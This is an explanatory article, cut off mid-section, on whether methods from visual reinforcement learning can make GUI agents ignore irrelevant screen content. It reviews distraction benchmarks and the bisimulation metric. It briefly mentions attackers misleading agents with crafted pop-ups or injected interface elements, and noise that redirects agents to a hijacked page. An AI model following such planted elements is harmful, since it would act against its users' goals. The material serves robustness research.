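# Can invariance methods from visual reinforcement learning make GUI agents ignore irrelevant content?

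## What does it mean for an agent to ignore irrelevant content?

A graphical user interface (GUI) agent is an AI model that carries out a written instruction by reading a screen and clicking, typing or scrolling. Much of what it reads has nothing to do with the instruction. When asked to buy a train ticket, for example, the agent may receive an image that contains hotel offers and a chat bubble as well as the timetable, and it may click on the offers or the chat bubble.

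Researchers in visual reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from images by trial and error, work on a similar problem. Their agents are mostly simulated robots, and the irrelevant content is mostly scenery. They have developed several kinds of training methods that make a robot's behaviour depend less on the scenery. It is an open question how much of this work applies to GUI agents, because which content on a screen is irrelevant depends on the instruction.

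### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning models an agent interacting with its surroundings in a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and chooses an action, such as a torque on a joint. The surroundings move to a new state and return a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. The standard formal model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action.

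A state is a full description of the situation, and an observation is the part or picture of it that the agent receives. Even a small image contains thousands of numbers, while the facts that matter may be only a few positions and speeds. Many agents therefore have an encoder, which turns an observation into a shorter list of numbers called an internal representation. The policy uses this representation to choose actions.

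Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that a representation should keep the information the task needs and not change with noise or distractions. For example, a self-driving car in a city needs to know about the traffic lights and the positions and speeds of other vehicles, but not the colour of the buildings or the type of roadside tree. Including too much information can slow learning down, and including too little can prevent the agent from learning the best policy.

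A distractor is anything in the observation that does not affect which action is right for the current task. The tree is a distractor for the car, but it would not be one for a robot that prunes trees.

### The Distracting Control Suite

Much of the evidence on distractors in control comes from the DeepMind Control Suite, a popular set of small physics problems in which an agent moves a simulated body. Its images are unusually clean because the camera view, lighting and background stay constant. Every change in the image therefore reflects a change in something that matters, so an agent can do well without learning to filter anything out.

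*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) adds three kinds of distractor to six of the tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, catching a ball in a cup, spinning an object with a finger, reaching a target with a jointed arm, making a simplified cheetah run, and making a simplified walker walk.

- Videos of real scenes play behind the robot, from a pool of up to 60 clips. When a clip reaches its end it runs backwards, so the picture never jumps.
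- The colours of all the bodies in the scene change at random.
- The camera moves around the robot, rolls, and goes nearer or farther away.

An experimenter can set the strength of the colour and camera changes on a scale from 0 to 1 and choose how many videos to use. Each distractor can stay fixed for a whole episode (one attempt at the task) or change from frame to frame. The distractors don't affect the simulated physics, so a torque that keeps the pole upright against the plain background also keeps it upright in front of a video. A lower score therefore reflects difficulty with perception rather than a harder physical problem.

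The three distractors differ greatly in how much harm they do. Stone and colleagues trained agents on the clean tasks and then switched the distractors on. The best methods lost half their score at a colour setting of 0.6, but at a camera setting of only 0.2. Backgrounds were the most harmful, and the methods lost half their score when the video made up less than a tenth of a blend with the original background.

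Combining distractors lowered scores more than their separate effects would suggest, even for agents trained with the distractors present. With mild, moving distractors, one such agent kept 80% of its clean score under camera motion alone, 97% under colour changes and 87% under background videos. Multiplying those figures gives an expected 68%, but the agent kept only 42% with all three at once. The experimenters also set a floor for comparison by turning the camera backwards so that the agent could see nothing relevant. At medium difficulty with moving distractors, the ordinary agents barely beat this blind one.

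The suite is still in use. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with ten others on the same six tasks.

### A formal model of irrelevant content

*Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (Efroni, Misra and colleagues, 2021) formalizes this kind of problem as the exogenous block MDP. Its example is an agent walking along a path beside a pond in a park. Only the agent's position on the path matters, but its camera also captures ducks, ripples, passers-by and changes in the light.

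This noise has a pattern over time, unlike photographic grain, which is random in every frame. A duck on the left of one frame will be somewhere near the left in the next, so an algorithm that learns by predicting what comes next can use up its capacity on predicting ducks.

The model has a hidden state z, which the agent never sees directly, and z splits into two parts:

z = (s, ξ)

Here s is the part that matters, such as the position on the path, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the noise, such as the arrangement of the ducks. When the agent takes an action a, the chance of each possible next state factors into two separate pieces:

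P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(ξ′ | ξ)

The next position depends on the current position and the action, and the next arrangement of ducks depends only on the current arrangement, so the agent cannot move the ducks and the ducks cannot block the agent. The reward R(s, a) depends on s and the action but not on ξ.

The word "block" in the name refers to a further assumption that each hidden state produces its own set of possible observations, and that these sets do not overlap. Any single image therefore contains enough information to recover z, and with it s. This is a strong assumption, since it rules out cases where a passer-by hides the path from view.

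If the conditions hold, there is a function that takes any image and returns exactly s. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni et al., 2025) calls this function the oracle encoder and uses it to define perfect filtering. A perfect encoder gives identical representations to two images of the same spot on the path, even if the ducks are in different places, and a different representation to an image from ten metres further on.

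The encoder has to ignore irrelevant content and keep the information the agent needs. An encoder that turned every image into the same list of numbers would ignore the ducks, but it would also lose everything else. Efroni and colleagues call this error over-abstraction, which means merging situations that differ in ways that matter. Under-abstraction is the opposite error, where the encoder treats every arrangement of ducks as a different situation. If the path has 20 positions and the ducks have 1,000 arrangements, there are 20,000 hidden states, but the agent only needs to tell apart the 20 positions.

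Under the model, content can be relevant even if the agent cannot control it. In the arm-reaching task in the Distracting Control Suite, the target appears at a random position in each episode and no action moves it, but its position determines the reward, so it belongs in s. Freed and colleagues suspect that many earlier methods do badly on this task because their representations favour the things that the agent's actions change and underrepresent the target.

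### What a GUI agent receives and does

*OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real operating system and describes the computer-using agent's job as a decision process of this kind. The observation consists of the written instruction together with a screenshot, an accessibility tree, or both. An accessibility tree is a structured text listing of the elements on the screen, of the kind that screen readers for blind users rely on. The action is a short piece of code, such as a click at the point (300, 540) or a key combination. Almost every step earns a reward of zero, because a script checks the outcome only at the end, when it awards up to 1.

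Agents usually receive a history as well. *Imagine to Act* (2026) describes a phone agent that receives the current screenshot, the user's goal and a running record of its progress at every step. Desktop agents work similarly. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for running its Claude models on a desktop, the model replies to a request with one or more of 17 actions, such as a left click at [512, 742], measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The developer's program carries out the actions and returns the results, including any new screenshot. The whole exchange stays in the message list that the model reads on its next turn.

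A distractor can reach a GUI agent through several parts of its input. An advertisement may appear as pixels in the screenshot, as a line of text in the accessibility tree, and in the agent's history after it has left the screen.

### One shop page, two instructions

Suppose a page in an online shop shows a kettle with a button to buy it, a price list of all the kettles on sale, and a banner with a coupon code for towels. If a user tells the agent to "buy the cheapest kettle", the price list and the button matter. The banner is a distractor, because the coupon does not change which kettle is cheapest. If another user tells the agent to "copy the coupon code" from the same page, the banner is the target, and the kettle and the price list are distractors.

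The screen is identical in both cases, but in the terms of the exogenous block MDP, the banner belongs to ξ under the kettle instruction and to s under the coupon instruction. The prices also show that content the agent can't control can still be relevant. The agent's clicks don't change them, but they determine which kettle is the right one.

*Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines distraction for GUI agents relative to the user's goal. It divides a screen's content into what is useful or necessary for that goal and what is irrelevant to it and may suggest another goal. Coupons are one of its examples of irrelevant content. Nobody in this setting is trying to deceive the agent, but the ordinary clutter on the page misled every model tested.

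The Distracting Control Suite has no equivalent of the coupon instruction. The cheetah never has to report what is happening in the video behind it, so its encoder can discard the video permanently. An encoder that permanently discarded banners would work for buying a kettle but not for finding coupons. Freed and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their method, which learns what to discard from a single reward function and must relearn its representation when the reward changes.

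### Invariance and equivariance

Invariance is the property that a representation or action stays the same when only distractors change. The usual definition is more general and covers any chosen set of changes to the input. *Equivariant Ensembles and Regularization for Reinforcement Learning in Map-based Path Planning* (2024) states it for a function f and a transformation L of its input x:

f(L[x]) = f(x)

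Equivariance is the property that the output changes in a known, matching way when the input changes. If K is the matching change to the output, then:

f(L[x]) = K[f(x)]

*SiT* (2024), which applies both ideas to reinforcement learning, describes the equivariant case as "a corresponding and predictable transformation" of the output.

When irrelevant content changes on a shop page, an agent sometimes needs to keep its click in the same place and sometimes needs to move it. Suppose the button for the cheapest kettle sits at (400, 620). If the shop recolours its banner from red to green, the right click is still (400, 620), so the agent should be invariant to the change. If the shop makes the banner 80 pixels taller, everything below it slides down and the right click becomes (400, 700), even though the banner is still irrelevant. An agent whose output stayed the same would click 80 pixels above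 the button, perhaps on a different kettle.

The robots in the Distracting Control Suite do not face this problem. When the camera moves, the whole image shifts, but the correct joint torque stays the same, so the policy should be invariant even to a change of viewpoint. A click, unlike a torque, has a position in the image. A method that works well against camera motion in control may therefore teach a GUI agent to ignore scrolling, even though scrolling changes where the agent should click.

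Current GUI models are not reliably equivariant. *MVP* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied grounding, the step of finding the screen element that an instruction refers to. It found that cropping a few pixels from a screenshot could change a model's predicted click from right to wrong, or from wrong to right.

An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by not using coordinates. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the web-page counterpart of the desktop tool, the accessibility tree gives each element a label such as "ref_2", and the model can click an element by giving its label. The label stays the same when the layout shifts, so the taller banner again requires no change in the output. Anthropic recommends labels wherever a page has a usable tree. Some content, such as an interface drawn directly as an image, often has no useful entry in the tree, so the model has to use pixel coordinates.

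### Four families of methods

Work on ignoring distractors in visual control falls largely into four families. Bisimulation methods train an encoder to treat two states as the same if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to equivalent next states. Data augmentation methods train on altered copies of observations, such as crops, recoloured images or restyled web pages. Contrastive methods train an encoder to place pairs of observations chosen as matches close together and other pairs far apart. Causal methods compare several environments to find features whose connection to the reward, or to the right action, holds in all of them.

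## How often does irrelevant content mislead GUI agents?

The value of these methods for GUI agents depends partly on how often irrelevant content makes the agents fail. Since 2024, several teams have measured this by adding pop-ups, advertisements and other clutter to screens. Their results range from almost no effect to agents failing most of the tasks they otherwise complete. The teams added different kinds of content and defined failure differently.

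### An early test on simulated screens

Ma and colleagues, who defined distraction relative to the user's goal, built 1,198 screenshots to test it. Each one comes with a goal and contains something that could lead the agent away from that goal. The screenshots cover four situations:

- Pop-up boxes (662 screens). The user wants to browse a shopping site, and a box on the homepage proposes something else. The right action is to decline or close the box.
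- Search (250 screens). An invented result sits among real Google results for the user's query, and any of the real ones is a right answer.
- Recommendations (176 screens). An invented product sits among real Amazon products related to what the user wants to buy.
- Chat (110 screens). The user wants to do something in the chat program Discord, while messages in the window explain how to do something else.

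Ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each proposed one next action for every screen. An action counted as gold if it served the user's goal, distracted if it followed the distraction, and invalid if it wasn't available on that screen.

GPT-4o chose the gold action in 74.31% of cases and the distracted one in 9.09%. Among the other nine models, the distracted rate ranged from 6.84% for SeeClick, which was trained specifically for interfaces, to 28.36% for GLM-4V, a general-purpose model. Almost half of SeeClick's actions were invalid, and a model that often fails to hit anything on the screen will also miss the advertisements, so its low rate doesn't show that it ignores distractions well.

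The overall figures average the rates from the four situations, which differ a great deal. GPT-4o followed 2.40% of the fake search results but 19.09% of the misleading chats. Chat has the fewest screens, so counting every screen equally would lower GPT-4o's overall rate to about 7%.

### Why better perception did not remove the problem

An agent might click on a pop-up because it can't make out what else is on the screen. To test this, Ma and colleagues made perception easier. Along with the screenshot, they gave the models a text list of the available actions, without marking which ones suited the goal. GPT-4o then followed the distraction more often in three of the four situations:

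| Situation | Gold, screenshot only | Gold, with list | Distracted, screenshot only | Distracted, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up boxes | 86.64% | 73.04% | 6.53% | 26.01% |
| Search | 94.00% | 84.40% | 2.40% | 15.20% |
| Recommendations | 92.05% | 94.32% | 7.95% | 5.68% |
| Chat | 24.55% | 67.27% | 19.09% | 30.00% |

The list helped GPT-4o name real options. On the pop-up screens, its invalid actions fell from 6.83% to 0.94%. But its distracted actions rose by more than 19 percentage points, and most of that increase replaced gold actions, which fell by almost 14 points. On many screens where GPT-4o had closed the pop-up without the list, it now accepted the offer.

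A GUI agent has to work out what is on the screen and then decide which part of it serves the goal. The list helps only with the first step. It puts the button that accepts an offer next to the one that closes the box, without marking the offer as irrelevant. In the chat situation, where GPT-4o had proposed mostly invalid actions without the list, adding it raised both the gold and distracted rates.

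Pop-ups also make it harder to choose the right action. Closing a box has little to do with browsing a shop, so a model can't find the right action by picking the option closest in meaning to the goal. Ma and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to prioritize text with a special marker, and then put the marker on the user's goal. The model's distracted rate fell from 61.8% to 53.6% in the chat situation but hardly changed on pop-ups, going from 54.3% to 55.7%.

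These numbers come from tests in which models from 2024 made a single decision on a still image, with no chance to notice a mistake and go back. The goal in the pop-up situation is also vague, since accepting a special offer is less clearly a mistake when the agent is browsing a shop than when it is trying to buy a kettle.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness by showing an agent pop-ups written to mislead it or, as in *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (2026), by adding interface elements to the screen.

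### Following, being blocked and misreading

Ma and colleagues counted how often an agent follows a distractor. On the kettle shopping page, that would mean clicking the towel coupon when the instruction is to buy a kettle. Irrelevant content can make an agent fail in two other ways. A pop-up may cover the button to buy the kettle, and the agent may be unable to close it. Or the clutter may cause the agent to misread the screen, so that it clicks slightly beside the button or assumes the kettle is already in the basket.

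This distinction affects whether the methods from visual control can help. If an agent follows the coupon banner or misplaces its click because of it, making the agent's output independent of the banner would fix the error. But a pop-up that covers the button changes which action is right, because the agent must now close the pop-up first. While it covers the button, the pop-up is not a distractor in the strict sense, and an agent that was perfectly invariant to it would keep clicking on a button it couldn't reach.

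Most later benchmarks have the agent attempt whole tasks and record how many it completes. Any of the three failures can lower the completion rate, but the rate doesn't show which one occurred.

### Disturbances on a live desktop

*AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied nine everyday disturbances to each of OSWorld's 369 desktop tasks, for 3,321 combinations. Five of the disturbances change what the agent sees: pop-ups, marks drawn on the screen, subtitles, overlapping windows from other programs and a change of resolution. The other four are stray mouse clicks, minimized windows, a lost network connection and a demand to log in.

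On the project's web page, Sun and colleagues report a drop of 5.47% under these disturbances. The figure is for UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone, a fairly small model trained to operate interfaces. It completed 24.21% of the undisturbed tasks and averaged 18.74% across ten conditions, so the drop is 5.47 percentage points, or more than a fifth of its successes. This slightly understates the harm because the undisturbed score is one of the ten values in the average. Over the nine disturbances alone, the average is 18.13% and the drop is 6.08 points.

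The average also combines disturbances with very different effects. Marks on the screen lowered UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score by less than 1 point, subtitles by about 1.5 points and overlapping windows by about 5. Pop-ups lowered it by almost 14 points, to 10.28%, or about 38 of the 369 tasks, compared with about 89 without disturbances. Changing the resolution was nearly as harmful, but it isn't a distractor, since it moves the buttons and therefore the correct place to click.

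The general-purpose models in the comparison are less informative. GPT-4o completed only 5.38% of the undisturbed tasks, so it had few successes to lose.

Sun and colleagues reversed much of the damage from pop-ups by retraining UI-TARS-1.5-7B on disturbed tasks and adding a second copy of the model that describes each change on the screen. The score with pop-ups rose to 21.51%, and the score on undisturbed tasks rose to 27.80%.

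### Interruptions that agents cannot simply close

In *D-GARA* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues interrupted 152 live tasks in popular Android apps, including shopping, map and video apps. When certain words appear on the screen, their software shows a low-battery warning, a permission request, an update prompt or a similar message, or it crashes the app. The agent's response affects what happens next. For example, if the agent denies a map app access to the phone's location, the app closes, and if it allows access, the settings menu opens and the agent has to navigate back.

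Interruptions lowered the success rates of all five models, by an average of 17.5 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 80.26% to 68.42% and GPT-4o from 69.08% to 60.53%. AgentCPM-GUI-8B, a small model trained for phone interfaces, fell by more than half, from 59.87% to 26.97%.

Chen and colleagues also report a robust success rate, the share of the tasks an agent completed without an interruption that it also completed with one. GPT-4o's was 66.67%, but interruptions probably did not cause all the failures in the remaining third. The reported percentages correspond to 105 tasks completed without interruptions, 92 with them and 70 in both conditions, so GPT-4o completed 22 tasks only when it was interrupted. Interruptions are unlikely to have helped that often, so part of the difference is probably ordinary variation from one run to the next.

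The messages did much more harm when the agent could not dismiss them. Many dialogs include a button for dismissing them, such as "Close" beside "Install Now", and the agents usually chose it. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues removed that button, so the agent had to install the update and then return to its task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open general-purpose model, had a robust success rate of 96.15% with two buttons and 41.27% with one. For AgentCPM-GUI-8B, the rates were 82.35% and 9.30%.

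Newer models have trouble with interruptions too. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 149 tasks across ten websites, with and without pop-ups that they had to deal with before continuing. It measured how many milestones agents reached within each task, not only the final result. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 55.5% of the milestones on the clean sites and 39.8% with pop-ups, while Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 55.0% to 42.3%. Computer science graduate students reached every milestone in both versions, though the pop-ups raised their average from 7.0 steps to 9.7.

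Bai and colleagues also cluttered the pages' underlying code with things such as hidden elements, decoys and text broken into fragments. The agents read this code as well as the screenshots, but the clutter did less harm than the pop-ups. It lowered GPT-5.2's score by about 6 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by about 3.5.

*GUI-Robust* (2025), by Yang, Song and colleagues, reports the steepest fall in performance. It tested agents on recorded tasks from websites and Windows programs, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 21.61% of the normal tasks and 4.73% of the abnormal ones. But only two of the seven kinds of anomaly, advertising pop-ups and cookie notices, are irrelevant content. The others are failed actions, login pages, CAPTCHAs, slow loading and lost connections, and for some of these the agent should wait or ask a person for help.

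The comparison has two further weaknesses. The normal and abnormal sets contain different tasks rather than two versions of the same ones, so the abnormal set may simply be harder. The agents also worked from recorded screenshots, so every action had to match the recording and an agent could not recover from a mistake.

### Misreading the screen

The evidence for misreading comes mostly from individual cases, so these studies don't show how common it is. Sun and colleagues describe UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicking beside its target when there were marks or subtitles on the screen, and working in the wrong window when several were open. When something else closed a window, the model attributed this to its own last action. In another case, a stray click opened a menu while the model was creating a file, and the model shifted its attention to the menu.

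An agent can still misread the screen after an interruption is over. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o had to find a book in a shopping app and put it in the basket. It typed the title, and then the app crashed. GPT-4o recognized the crash, reopened the app and returned to the search page, but it pressed the search button without typing the title again. It relied on its history, which recorded that it had already entered the title, even though the search box now contained a suggestion from the shop.

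Yang and colleagues' results suggest that abnormal tasks impair an agent's decisions more than its ability to locate things on the screen. UI-TARS-1.5-7B found the right position about as often on abnormal tasks as on normal ones (61.77% against 62.33%), but it chose the right action less often (28.88% against 35.36%). When a login page appeared unexpectedly on one website, the model tried to click on the site's name instead of reporting the problem, which would have sent it into an endless loop.

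### Pop-ups in an accessibility tree

Pop-ups look much less harmful in *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), by Zhang, Sun and colleagues. The team wrote advertisements, surveys and notifications into the accessibility tree, so the models received them as text. They froze each task with the pop-up present and asked the model for its next action. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then judged whether the action was faithful to the task and to what was on the screen.

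The rate of clear failures on pop-ups was between 0% and 2.1% for 11 of the 13 models, including GPT-4o. It was 8.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because o4-mini's judgments matched those of human judges on only about three quarters of a sample drawn from the whole benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger models detect more of what is on the screen, including more irrelevant cues. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o, also one of the stronger models tested, had a failure rate of zero. They also suggest that pop-ups are easier to ignore in text than in images.

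This second idea fits poorly with Ma and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o followed more pop-ups when it received the available actions as text. Differences between the two tests could explain the conflict, since Ma and colleagues' models had a loose goal and a bare list of possible actions, while the *MIRAGE-Bench* models were in the middle of a specific task and had a record of their earlier steps. Neither team ran a direct test, which would show the same model the same pop-ups once in a screenshot and once in an accessibility tree.

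### The newest models tested

The most recent models in these benchmarks are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them in seven agent programs, the software that passes screens to a model and carries out its actions. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's computer-use program, and GPT-5.5 ran in the other six. The benchmark has 207 tasks, each in a clean and a noisy version, with 42 kinds of noise. An agent had three attempts at each version and passed if at least one succeeded.

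Every agent passed fewer tasks with noise. The best agent, Self-Operating Computer, passed 85.6% of the clean tasks and 71.4% of the noisy ones. AppAgent, which operates phones, fell from 40.0% to 8.6%. Both agents used GPT-5.5 but were tested on different tasks.

The program that runs the model seems to matter a great deal. When noise changed the look of the screen in web tasks, Self-Operating Computer running GPT-5.5 lost 10.1% of its successes, while Browser-Use running the same model lost 41.4%. Self-Operating Computer works from screenshots alone and clicks at coordinates. Browser-Use also reads the page's structure and selects elements from it. Wu and colleagues treat the link between clicking by coordinates and smaller losses as exploratory, because the programs differ in many other ways.

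The 42 kinds of noise include irrelevant content, such as cookie banners, autoplaying videos and embedded advertisements, but also small fonts, tight line spacing, delays and phone calls. Noise that changed the look of the screen did the least harm overall. Agents lost 16.0% of their successes to it, against 35.3% for noise that affected timing. But they lost all their successes when a second web page appeared in a window inside the first, as some advertisements do. The result for each kind of noise rests on only about five tasks on average, since there were 207 tasks across the 42 kinds.

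Wu and colleagues did not measure how often an agent followed irrelevant content. Their closest measure is a safety score, the share of runs in which the agent avoided actions they had listed as unsafe for the task. For the agent running Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 98.6% on clean tasks to 78.6% on noisy ones. Some of the noise redirects the agent to a page announcing that someone has hijacked it, and reaching that page counts as unsafe. Both following a deceptive element and other risky behaviour can therefore lower the score, and it isn't comparable to GPT-4o's 9.09% in the 2024 test. None of these benchmarks gives a rate at which GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 follows harmless irrelevant content, and none includes their successors.

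## Does bisimulation remove distractors?

Screenshots and robot camera images don't come with labels for irrelevant content, such as a banner on a page or a video playing behind the robot. Bisimulation methods treat a detail as relevant if it affects the rewards the agent can collect, now or later. In theory, this removes the irrelevant content. Methods that learn bisimulation as a distance between states have had mixed results, and the distances seem to add little. A 2026 method that uses the same idea without distances does much better.

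### The bisimulation relation

Under the bisimulation rule, states x and y are equivalent if two conditions, one on rewards and one on next states, hold for every action a:

R(x, a) = R(y, a)

P(G | x, a) = P(G | y, a) for every group G of equivalent states

Here P(G | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from x to a state in the group G, no matter which one.

A simple procedure finds the groups of equivalent states, even though the rule looks circular because it defines equivalence in terms of those same groups. The procedure starts with all the states in one group. It splits a group whenever two members give different rewards or have different chances of reaching some other group, and stops when no group needs splitting.

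The park path from the exogenous block MDP has 20 positions and 1,000 arrangements of ducks. If the agent earns a reward only at a bench at the far end, the first split separates the 1,000 states at the bench from the other 19,000. The next split separates the states one step away from the bench, because a step forward from there reaches the reward. The splitting continues back along the path until there are 20 groups, one for each position. States that differ only in the arrangement of ducks stay in the same group, because the ducks affect neither the reward nor the agent's next position.

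Only the coarsest grouping that satisfies the rule discards every detail about the ducks. Putting each of the 20,000 states in its own group also trivially satisfies both conditions, but it keeps all of those details.

The coarsest grouping also depends on what counts as an action. *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (Huang, Freed and Choset, 2026) gives the example of driving to a shop. A driver who plans one turn at a time needs to know which lane the car is in. If a single skill covers the whole drive, the driver only needs to know roughly where in the city the car is, because the skill handles the lanes. Huang and colleagues prove that chaining skills into longer ones never forces a planner to distinguish more states, and can let it distinguish fewer.

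### From groups to distances

Exact equivalence is too strict for most practical uses. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) illustrates this with four states, one of which gives a reward. If one state leads to the reward with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51, the two belong to different groups, however small the reward is. Probabilities are usually estimated, so a tiny error can separate states that should be grouped together.

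Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no rule with a distance, the bisimulation metric. *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives it in this form:

d(x, y) = the maximum over actions a of |R(x, a) − R(y, a)| + γ × W(P(x, a), P(y, a))

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states. Turning one distribution into the other means moving probability between states. Moving an amount p from state u to state v adds p · d(u, v) to a total, and W is the smallest possible total. If an action always leads from x to u and from y to v, W is d(u, v).

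The distance d appears on both sides of the formula, so the calculation is iterative. It starts with every distance at zero, computes new distances from the right-hand side, and repeats with those. Each round reduces the remaining error to at most γ times its previous size, so the distances converge to a single answer.

Two views of the same spot on the park path might differ only in whether a duck is on the left or the right. The reward term for these views is zero because the reward depends only on the position. Each next position has the same probability from both views, so the calculation of the next-state term can pair next states that share a position. Those pairs had distance zero in the previous round, so moving probability between them adds nothing to the distance. The distance therefore stays at zero in every round. Luo and colleagues prove that in every exogenous block MDP, two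 observations that differ only in the irrelevant part have a bisimulation distance of exactly 0.

Now suppose states x and y each lead back to themselves whatever the agent does. The reward at every step is 1 in x and 0 in y. Because this difference of 1 recurs forever, with γ = 0.9 the distance between the states satisfies d = 1 + 0.9d, so d = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The successive rounds give 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10.

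The metric is useful because it limits how much the values of two states can differ. The optimal value V* of a state is the total discounted reward that the best policy collects from it. For any two states:

|V*(x) − V*(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

In the example, the values are 10 and 0, so the difference equals the distance. An encoder that places states at these distances can merge nearby states without losing much reward. Merging states at distance zero loses none, because they have the same best actions as well as the same value.

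The bound works in only one direction, since states with equal values can be far apart. Suppose that in one state pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 at every step and pressing the right button gives 0, while in another state the rewards are reversed. Both states have a value of 10, but the distance between them is 10. An agent needs this separation because it has to press different buttons in the two states.

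### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Computing the metric exactly is impractical for images. The method in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* compares every pair of states, and its running time grows roughly with the fourth power of the number of states. The metric also requires a maximum over actions, which is hard to compute when there are infinitely many possible actions, as with a robot's joint torques.

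*Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) removed the maximum from the metric, so that it compares only what happens when the agent follows a particular policy. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister et al., 2020) built on this to train an encoder for control. The resulting method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), became a standard point of comparison.

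DBC takes two observations, i and j, from the agent's stored experience. If c is the encoder's representation of an observation, the training loss is:

J = ( ‖c_i − c_j‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ × W₂ )²

- ‖c_i − c_j‖₁ is the current distance between the two representations. Each is a list of 50 numbers, and the distance adds up the absolute differences between them.
- |r_i − r_j| is the difference between the rewards that the agent received after the two observations.
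- W₂ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance. A learned dynamics model predicts the next representation from the current one and the action, in the form of a bell curve for each number. For bell curves, W₂ has a simple formula based on the differences between their means and widths.
- The square makes the loss zero when the current distance equals the sum of the other two terms, and positive otherwise.

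For example, suppose two representations are 3 apart, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.2, the predicted next representations are 1 apart, and γ is 0.9. The target distance is 0.4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3, and the loss is (3 − 1.3)² = 2.89. Training then moves the two representations closer together while holding the predictions fixed, so the encoder can't reduce the loss by changing the target.

Training alternates between updating the policy, the encoder and the dynamics model. The policy is trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, whose estimates of future reward also help train the encoder. The loss does not require the encoder to reproduce the image. Many earlier methods did require this, which forced their representations to include the background.

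Zhang and colleagues placed videos of people's everyday activities behind the robots of the DeepMind Control Suite. DBC did substantially better with these videos than methods based on reconstruction or contrastive learning, although a method based on reconstructing images generally did best with plain backgrounds. In a highway driving simulator with clouds, shadows and changing light, agents trained with DBC drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for plain SAC. This comparison used only three training runs per method.

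### Gaps between the metric and the loss

The proof that states that differ only in background have distance zero applies to the original metric, which takes a maximum over all actions. It doesn't always apply to the policy-dependent version that DBC approximates. Luo and colleagues show how it can fail even when the policy is optimal.

Suppose an agent on the park path can collect a reward of 9 now or wait one step and collect 10. At γ = 0.9, both choices are worth 9. An optimal policy could therefore collect at once when the ducks are on the left and wait when they are on the right. The immediate rewards would then be 9 and 0, so the policy-dependent metric would place the two views of the same spot at least 9 apart. The metric removes the ducks only if the policy's choices already don't depend on them.

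The loss also differs from the metric because the stored rewards come from earlier versions of the policy, while the metric concerns the current one, and because the dynamics model makes errors. Freed and colleagues also object to the next-state term. In the metric's definition, W is calculated using the bisimulation distance itself, which the method is meant to find. DBC instead uses the straight-line distance between representations.

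Zhang and colleagues do give a guarantee that allows for errors in the learned distances. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the metric is rescaled so that distances also lie between 0 and 1, merging states within ε of each other changes the optimal values by at most 2(ε + L)/(1 − γ)². L is the largest error in any learned distance, and the formula assumes that the metric and the agent use the same discount factor, γ. DBC's experiments used γ = 0.99, which makes the bound 20,000 × (ε + L). Values in this setting can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if ε + L is below 0.005, which requires every learned distance to be accurate to within half a percent of the full range.

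### Testing the metric loss separately

DBC and its successors train the encoder with several losses at once, so a high score doesn't show that the metric loss made the encoder ignore the background. Luo and colleagues tried to separate the effects. They tested five metric methods on 370 combinations of task and noise, using 34 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. In 20 of the tasks, the agent receives a list of numbers, such as joint angles, with random numbers mixed in. In the other 14, it receives images with altered backgrounds.

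The five methods were DBC, DBC-normed, MICo, SimSR and RAP. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) introduced DBC-normed, which stops representations from growing larger than the metric could require. MICo and SimSR avoid the Wasserstein calculation by comparing sampled next states, and RAP estimates the reward term more carefully. If a state has two equally likely outcomes, two independent samples will often differ, so MICo can assign a positive distance between a state and itself.

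The comparison also included plain SAC and DeepMDP. DeepMDP trains its encoder to predict the reward and the encoder's own next representation, which is known as self-prediction. These two tasks correspond to the two conditions of the bisimulation relation, but DeepMDP has no metric loss and so doesn't use distances between pairs of states.

To measure filtering directly, Luo and colleagues introduced the denoising factor. They take an observation and measure how far its representation is from two kinds of comparison:

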